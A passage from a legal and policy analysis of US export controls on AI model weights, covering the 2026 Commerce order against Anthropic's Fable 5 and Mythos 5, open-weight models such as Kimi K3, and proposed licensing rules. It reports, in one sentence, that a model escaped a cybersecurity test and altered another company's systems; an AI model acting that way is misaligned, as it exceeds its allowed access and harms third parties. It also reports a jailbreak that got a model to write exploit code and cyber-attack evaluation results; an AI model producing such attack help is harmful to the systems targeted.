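Requiring a licence before release could have stopped an American company from publishing its weights, although the company might have challenged the requirement as a prior restraint. BIS could have claimed jurisdiction over a Chinese company's weights through the clause on foreign-made models, but it could not realistically have kept them offline. Such a requirement could therefore keep dangerous weights out of circulation for a while if Americans make the strongest open models, but it would mainly hold back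 American developers if a Chinese laboratory has already published something as good.

On balance, the exemption was reasonable for the models that existed when BIS wrote it. Its main fault was that BIS named no capability or event that would make it reconsider, so it might not have revisited the exemption until after someone had published a dangerous model.

### Eighteen months on the books

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule's requirements. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

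BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nvidia, which had argued that the rule would distort the market and weaken American leadership, welcomed the rule's rescission, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

A press release cannot remove an entry from the Commerce Control List, however, and 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS published a rule removing it. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that Commerce was operating as though it had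 rescinded the rule.

Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule and was using its discretion over enforcement. GAO accepted that the rescission was not yet final but concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO's decision confirmed that the licence requirement still existed, so a company exporting closed weights above the threshold was relying on Commerce's choice not to enforce it, which had been announced in a press release. The decision did not make Commerce start enforcing 4E091.

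BIS removed entry 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in its new rule on chips and data centres. BIS says in the rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few of the chip provisions. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027, but the removal has already taken effect. The clause on foreign-made weights applied only to models in that entry, so it no longer covers anything.

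The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, does not mention that the only listing of AI model weights had ended.

As of December 2026, closed weights are classified as EAR99, as is a company's secret training method. BIS can still require a licence from a particular company. According to National Law Review, it did so in June 2026 in an unpublished letter to Anthropic about two new models, reportedly citing the rules on military intelligence.

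## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. He used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it now needs a licence for the exports the letter describes. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Commerce had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

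Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Anthropic had let the public use one of the models but not download it, and the two exclusions were not written for that kind of release.

### From release to shutdown and back

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable, the version for general use, runs behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release on June 9 and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

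Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Under it, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff in California. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

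The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut the models off for everyone.

Company staff and officials then met almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had requested this restriction without issuing a public order.

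In a third letter, on June 30, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic continued to work with the government on access for its other partners.

### Two accounts of the danger

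In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not explain why that risk called for a worldwide restriction. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

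Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep this capability from any foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check. The comparison does not rule out a worse jailbreak, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It also describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials could reasonably worry about what the next jailbreak would release. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks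 the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Some people suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

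### The two powers Lutnick cited

One of the two was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence user or use. The section covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names some of the users, including Russia's GRU, and sets a presumption of denial for licence applications.

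Preventing military intelligence use is an odd basis for a worldwide order. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic needed a licence to give a Canadian accountant access to the models, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

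The government's best answer is that section 744.22(b) covers diversion as well as direct sales. A GRU officer could open an account through a company in a third country, and Anthropic admitted that it could not distinguish its users by nationality. That risk might justify requiring identity checks or blocking countries where diversion is common, but it is a weaker reason to bar a Canadian employee whom Anthropic already knows.

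Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, so BIS cannot use it to control anything covered by the published-information or fundamental-research exclusion, however serious the risk. A BIS letter about a published paper would have no legal effect under this section, even if the GRU were known to be reading the paper.

The other power comes from section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. The section requires the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly allows interim controls, such as informing one person that they need a licence. An expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used this power.

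Section 4817(b)(1) applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires several agencies to identify it through a process that includes public notice and comment. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the required process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS asked for public comments on emerging technologies in 2018 and listed AI as one candidate, but it would be a stretch to treat that request as a decision about a model released eight years later.

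Section 4817 also directs the secretary to impose these controls "under the Export Administration Regulations". Judging by that wording, the controls would probably not cover published technology either unless BIS changed the publication rule, but no court has considered the question.

Lutnick did not rely on entry 4E091, the 2025 listing for closed model weights, which was still formally in force.

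### Is using a hosted model an export?

A Fable user in Toronto sends a question to a data centre, where the model generates an answer. The user receives the answer but never the weights or the code.

Technology counts as released only when it reaches the foreign person. The user's session is an export only if using Fable reveals the model or the answer itself is something the EAR control.

The first theory conflicts with BIS's long-standing position that remote use of software is not an export. Mondaq (2026) traces that position to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked it. A court might give the bill little weight, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, but the three opinions would be harder to dismiss.

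According to a Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from its object code, yet giving a foreign colleague object code in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation also requires many questions, so a restriction on bulk use would fit that risk much better than a ban on every foreign user.

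The government could also argue that an Anthropic account works like a software key, a code that lets someone use a program, though it is not known to have done so. Since December 2024, section 734.19(b) has required a licence for a software key whenever exporting the program would need one. The wording gives this argument some support, but accepting it would reverse BIS's position on cloud services on the basis of a paragraph that doesn't mention them.

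The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein calls the weights the clearest fit for export control, and an engineer who works with the weight files receives them. A lawyer could still argue that weights resemble object code and so fall outside the deemed-export rule, but BIS classed them as technology in 2025. Rozenshtein also points out that restricting those employees could exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

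### Treating each answer as the export

Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could be the controlled technology. If a foreign user got instructions from Fable for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might count as technology for developing a listed item, and the user would certainly have received them. The Commerce Control List covers some technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

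This theory covers only some answers. When people ask Fable for a recipe or a contract summary, the answer usually could not help anyone develop a listed item. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether they could. The order also does not follow this theory, because Lutnick named the models themselves as the controlled items and, according to Mondaq, did not identify any listed item that they would help someone develop.

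The publication rule would also apply to answers. Information that Fable repeats from a public security manual is already outside the EAR, but a new attack that it generates for one customer has not been published. To comply, a company would have to determine which of millions of daily answers contained controlled information that was not already public.

### Can a subscription count as publication?

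Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in section 734.7, which the journal describes as covering widely disseminated software. The regulation lists subscriptions as one way to publish, and in much of the world anyone willing to pay could use Fable, just as anyone willing to pay for a magazine on chip design can read its articles.

The comparison with a magazine subscription fails because Fable's subscribers receive the model's answers but not the model itself. Section 734.7 excludes technology or software that the public can obtain, and the public could not obtain Fable's weights. The test is also whether people can pass the material on freely, regardless of how many use it, and customers of a locked model cannot give anyone a copy.

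Anthropic also restricts who can subscribe, and it does not offer its models in China. Its terms forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models. Mythos was even further from being published, since only selected partners could use it.

Anthropic could argue that access is not an export because users never receive the model. It would have had trouble combining this with a claim that the model was published, which would require showing that anyone could obtain it. Lawyers can plead both in the alternative, but the facts support the first argument much better.

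Commerce would have had a similar problem. If asking the model a question counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had been giving the model to nearly anyone who paid for an account, which begins to look like publication. No court has addressed either argument.

### What posting the weights would have changed

If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights on a public website on June 9, with a licence that let anyone copy and share them, the weights would have been published under section 734.7(a)(4) and no longer subject to the EAR. Lutnick could not have used section 744.22(b) against them three days later.

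This follows from the text, although BIS has never had to apply the rule to a model this capable. Neither exception in section 734.7 covers model weights, and the 2025 rule left published weights outside the EAR.

Posting the weights after June 12 would have been much riskier. In its defense, Anthropic could have cited BIS's guidance that publishing even a listed technology does not need the agency's permission, and argued that a letter to one company should not have more force than the list.

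The government would answer that the weights were still secret, and so subject to the EAR, when the company began to upload them. If the weights went to a server abroad, or if a foreign employee handled them before the page went live, the company had exported an unpublished item without the licence the letter required. The Export Control Reform Act makes it unlawful to act contrary to "any order" issued under it. Prosecutors could add that the company had published the weights purely to defeat a national security order.

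The regulations seem to favour the company on the posting itself, but this too is an inference, and relying on it would be reckless because a wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. A judge might also stop the upload because a release cannot be undone, which was the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about gun files. The company would reply, as Bernstein did, that the order is a prior restraint, but it would first have to persuade the court that weights are speech.

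### What sanctions law would have allowed

Sanctions would have created a new problem, but the Treasury Department would not have needed to show, as Commerce did, that using Fable released the model. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), covers many kinds of transactions, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia.

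But IEEPA contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the President from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its answers are arguably informational. However, the essay describes the Treasury's exemption as covering materials that already exist, and Fable writes each answer only after a user asks for it. A court could decide that a customer is buying a text-generation service rather than a publication.

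The amendment also has an exception for exports controlled under certain national security provisions of an older export law. Congress has since repealed most of that law, so it is unclear how much of the exception survives.

The emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited has a limit similar to the Berman Amendment. Under section 4817(b)(4), the secretary may not use that power to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. The essay describes the amendment as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack, which is correct for section 744.22(b), the other power Lutnick cited. If Fable counts as informational material, Lutnick could not have controlled it under section 4817 and would have had to rely on section 744.22(b) alone.

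### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. It sued the government in Washington on June 23. The company said the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block it while the case continued. It argued that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). Its complaint also raised the Berman Amendment.

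The last of those statutes was a weak basis for a lawsuit because Congress has largely exempted BIS's decisions from it. Legion had a stronger argument that Commerce had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. The cloud opinions and the lack of a public process both supported that argument.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce therefore never had to defend its theory of access in court. Kessler showed no sign of abandoning the theory. He told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

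### An order that works only on closed models

Those tools depend on how a developer has released its model.

| Release | What a letter under section 744.22(b) can control |
|---|---|
| Weights kept secret, public use over the internet | The weights. Its power over users' access is disputed |
| Weights sent privately to chosen partners | Any further export or transfer of the weights |
| Weights posted openly before the letter | Nothing that the developer posted, though unpublished versions are still covered |
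| Weights posted openly after the letter | Disputed, with a serious risk of prosecution |

Anthropic had kept its weights secret, put classifiers in front of the public version and limited the other version to selected partners. Because of those choices, the government could still order it to switch the models off. The same power would not have covered a less cautious company that had published the weights of an equally capable model. This looks unfair to Anthropic, and it gives developers who fear such an order a reason to publish early.

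That reason will seldom be decisive for a company that makes its money by selling access. It may matter more to a developer that is already inclined to release its models openly and does not want to negotiate with Commerce every time it finishes one.

Those who favour control can reply that the shutdown was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. The company stopped all use within hours, trained a new classifier and applied it to every user when Fable returned. If it had posted the weights on June 9, people around the world would have had copies by the time Lutnick wrote, and neither Anthropic nor the government could have recalled them. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so those copies would have had Mythos's hacking ability without the classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers.

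This is a strong reply, and it applies even if the June order was unlawful or the reported jailbreak was trivial. It shows that the government is weakest against the releases that are hardest to reverse. For an open model, an order is useful only if it comes before the developer posts the weights. The President's June 2 executive order on AI offers only a voluntary step at that stage, letting developers give the government access up to 30 days before release.

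But the reply depends on the model being able to do something dangerous that existing public models cannot. In their June 18 letter, the four House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models that anyone could still download had the same capability as Fable, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard.

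## Kimi K3 and proposals to control open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, fifteen days after Fable 5 came back online, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It took first place on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and was the first Chinese model to do so, according to National Law Review. TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that Moonshot had promised to post the weights by July 27 and later released them under a custom licence.

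BIS had no realistic way to stop the release. Lutnick's letter worked on Anthropic because the company has its staff and offices in the United States, whereas Moonshot is in China and was publishing its own work. Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in July and covered some weights trained by foreigners, but it exempted published weights. K3 was probably also trained with too little computation to reach the entry's threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that even the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold.

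Copies of K3 in the United States are subject to the EAR, like every other item in the country, unless an exclusion applies. An American who downloads K3 and sends it to Huawei therefore relies on the published-information exclusion in section 734.7, which applies only if Moonshot's custom licence lets people pass the files on freely.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability before its weights were due to be released. They published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

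The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The second test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table includes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Some of the ExploitBench figures come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

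| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

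The comparison has several limits. The simulated network had no active defenders, had a route through it built in on purpose, and carried no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real network would be harder. The institutes based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than those of the other models. To measure the American models' full ability, they also switched off the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers have to get past.

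In June, four House members had asked Lutnick whether open models could already do what Fable could. These results partly answer that question. Open models fell short of Fable on the hardest tasks, but according to Anthropic, even the older Kimi K2.7 could match what the reported jailbreak had produced.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. By December 3 that gap had grown to 93 days, because it grows each day until somebody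 publishes a better open model.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. The best downloadable weights are therefore Chinese, and they lead the best American ones by about three months.

Open models do worse at hacking than at general tasks. In October, the research group Epoch AI compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, UK AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened since July.

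The gap may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes an estimate of nine months, based on the reasoning that Chinese laboratories are losing access to rented chips and American ones have become better at blocking distillation. Raschka's December figures do not show the gap widening yet. They also leave out models that American companies have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

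### The dispute of summer 2026

The Trump administration initially supported open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed two open models from OpenAI and said the administration had turned away from an earlier debate in Washington about banning such models. He wrote that America should offer the best open models and export them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models* (2025).

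Kimi K3 tested that position. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of a distillation attack, meaning unauthorised distillation of a rival's model. He said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to avoid detection. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said within hours that sanctions and Entity List designations could follow where distillation amounted to theft. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it almost certain that some Chinese technology companies would be added to the Entity List.

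Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would do little to control Kimi's weights, because the listing would restrict what people send to Moonshot, and downloading Kimi is not an export. An American would need a licence to email Moonshot an unpublished fix for the model, but could post the same fix publicly without one. Blocking sanctions would be much harsher, because they would generally stop Americans from dealing with Moonshot. A challenger could argue that the Berman Amendment protects weights as informational material, but no court has decided whether it does.

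More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026). They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and let defenders use models comparable to the attackers'. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions". They also distinguished ordinary distillation, which developers use to improve their own models, from unlawful copying, which they wanted the government to address with narrower legal tools.

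Nvidia signed and led the wider campaign with a new group called the Little Tech Association. Nvidia has a commercial interest, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips. OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed. Amazon was missing at first, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, but appears in the later list of signatories.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It sells access to closed models and had itself complained about distillation, so it had less reason than most to defend open weights. However, declining to sign is not the same as asking for a ban, and some signatories also keep their best models closed.

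The campaign seems to have worked. By mid-August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing the cyber abilities of "state-of-the-art" models before release, and it reportedly covered only closed models. The White House did not publish the text or explain why it left out open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests it did so because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model after a review, and because officials wanted American companies to publish more models that could compete with China's.

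### Where a control could work

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, "but only at the right chokepoints".

The earliest such point is the supply of chips, which a developer needs before it has a model to publish. Chip restrictions avoid the publication rule completely and apply to Chinese developers as well as American ones. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the developer of the GLM models delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But chip controls slow the development of harmless models along with dangerous ones.

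In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes controls just before a model's release and on the companies that distribute it afterwards. He opposes a general ban on open models, but objects that the government tests only closed models for dangers that open ones share. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, for example, escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously.

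He wants Congress to make the reviews mandatory and to ban models that fail them. He argues that a ban on downloadable files could work because most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Determined criminals might still find a banned model, he says, but ordinary companies would avoid it, as they avoid the rest of the dark web. He relies on cooperation with China for facilities outside American jurisdiction, and would make passing the reviews a condition of selling to Americans.

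MacCarthy makes a convincing case for testing, since a review can tell the government and the public what a model can do even if someone later removes its safeguards. He is less convincing when he argues that closed models have the same weakness because distillation and fine-tuning can strip their protections too. Anthropic retrained a classifier and applied it to every Fable user in July. Moonshot cannot do that for copies of K3 on other people's computers, so reviewers of an open model have to assume that its safeguards will fail.

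His plan would also need more than export law, because the EAR govern what leaves the United States or reaches foreigners, and a ban on Americans downloading a Chinese model would regulate neither.

### Testing a narrow exception to section 734.7

BIS could require a licence before an American company posts weights by adding a paragraph (d) to section 734.7, based on paragraph (c), the rule for gun files. Under the new paragraph, the weights of any model above a capability threshold would remain subject to the EAR even after someone put them online. Papers, talks and training code would remain exempt.

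Besides that paragraph, BIS would need a new list entry with a worldwide licence requirement, because weights have been EAR99 since it removed entry 4E091. It would also have to amend section 734.8, or a laboratory could argue that its weights were the results of fundamental research and that it had always intended to publish them.

The threshold would determine whom the rule affected. Raschka gives Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on December 3, a score of 368, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

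| Threshold on the index | Effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 320 | Amazon needs a licence to post Ergo, while Moonshot still offers a better model |
| 330 | Ergo is free, but Americans need a licence to send copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro abroad |
| 340 | No existing open model is covered. Anthropic would need a licence to post Fable 5.2 |

The lowest threshold is hard to defend because it keeps an American model offline while foreigners download a stronger Chinese one. Under the middle threshold, Hugging Face, an American company, would need a licence to let foreigners download Kimi from its servers, so they would go to a Chinese site instead. A start-up in Boston that adapted Kimi might also need licences for its foreign engineers, unless BIS exempted them as it did in 2025.

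Only the highest threshold is limited to releases that would give foreigners something new. It would stop an American company from publishing a model more capable than any open one, whether by choice or to escape an order like Lutnick's. If open models stayed about three months behind, the control would delay foreign access to that level of capability by about three months, until someone abroad published an equivalent. For hacking, the delay might be six or seven months. The delay would help if defenders used it to find and fix vulnerabilities, but no leading American company has shown any sign of publishing its best model, so the rule would mostly be a precaution.

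An average score is a poor measure of danger, and a hacking test would be better. In July, the leading American models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half the ExploitBench tasks, while K3 and GLM-5.2 never did, so a threshold based on that ability would have separated the two groups. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open model will reach the threshold around the start of 2027. The threshold would then have to rise, as the one in the 2025 rule did, or BIS would be controlling an ability already available in a model that anyone could download.

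The exception would not stop Moonshot from publishing. Kratsios's allegation about the servers in Thailand suggests how BIS might claim jurisdiction over the company's weights, but in practice BIS could only punish Americans who passed the weights on.

### Are weights speech?

A developer who wanted to post a model without a licence would probably challenge the exception as a prior restraint. No court has decided whether model weights are speech.

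Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs for two reasons. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. The second is that companies have a right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recognised for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barthold argues that developers exercise the same control when they choose a model's training data, objectives and guardrails.

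Even if a model's outputs are protected speech, a developer would need a further argument to protect its weights. The developer could argue that the weights record all those choices, or that nobody can receive an open model's answers without first receiving the weights. The second argument has some support from a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, although paper and ink are not speech. The government would reply that its rule covered dangerous software in general and did not single out publishers.

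The case against treating weights as speech is that they are a huge set of numbers that no person wrote or can read. A training program sets them, and most people download them to run the model. In these respects, they are closer to object code, on which Judge Fletcher took no position in *Bernstein*, than to the source code that the Sixth Circuit protected in *Junger*.

*The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the case law when it claims that courts have consistently held code to be protected expression. In February 2026 the Third Circuit required Defense Distributed to show that its particular use of code communicated ideas. Under that test, protection might vary between model releases. An academic group that posts a small model so that others can study how it stores facts is communicating with fellow researchers. A company that posts a model for customers to run has a weaker claim, even if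 the files look alike. The proposed exception would mainly affect the second kind of release, which helps the government's case.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is an open question whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. This is prudent, because if the government assumed weights were not speech, a court could strike down the whole scheme years later, after developers had built their plans around it.

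BIS's ordinary procedure lacks several of the safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel wanted. A deadline for at least a preliminary answer looks feasible, because UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on K3 a week after its release. Prompt court review would be a bigger change, because Congress would have to allow it.

Even with good procedure, the government would have to show under *Junger* that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. It would struggle to show this for a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could make a serious case for one that was well ahead of every public model at breaking into computers. A high threshold that moves with the best open model is therefore both more useful and easier to defend in court. Such an exception would have a fair chance of surviving if it included protections like Vagle's, but a court that followed Fletcher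 would probably strike it down without them.

MacCarthy's ban on failed models would also face the objection that it restricts what Americans may receive. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A Chinese model that helps people break into networks is much more dangerous than a pamphlet, but the government would have to prove the danger.

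### American developers under such a rule

Chinese models already dominate much of the market for open-weight models. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 they handled roughly 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for about 40 percent of new adapted models on Hugging Face.

If American developers had to wait for licences while Chinese ones kept publishing, this share would probably grow. American companies would still build on open weights, but more of those weights would come from laboratories that answer to the Chinese government. A developer would have to test each model, apply for a licence, and perhaps identify everyone who downloaded the model. An article on Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful and do little about foreign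 risks.

These burdens depend heavily on the threshold. At 340, Amazon could have published Ergo without a licence, and so could any other American developer whose model was no better than Kimi. The licence requirement would burden a company that wanted to take the lead in open models, which the administration says it wants an American company to do. Such a company would also have trouble planning, because it might spend a year on a model without knowing whether BIS would let it release the weights. A deadline for decisions would help, as would a rule ending the licence requirement once someone else publishes an equally capable model.

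### China's draft controls

Much of the objection to an American rule rests on the expectation that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that could restrict them. The draft would require licences to export the weights of advanced models, as well as secret material such as source code and training techniques. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

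- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model is at a "global leading" level, meaning the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, safety, usage or several other qualities.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, but Kimi K3 and three others exceeded the second. The ministry planned to take comments for a month, but companies had to register certain exports immediately, including licences of Chinese technology to foreigners. It was unclear whether posting weights publicly counted as such an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

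The draft does not amount to a ban. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the announcement. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

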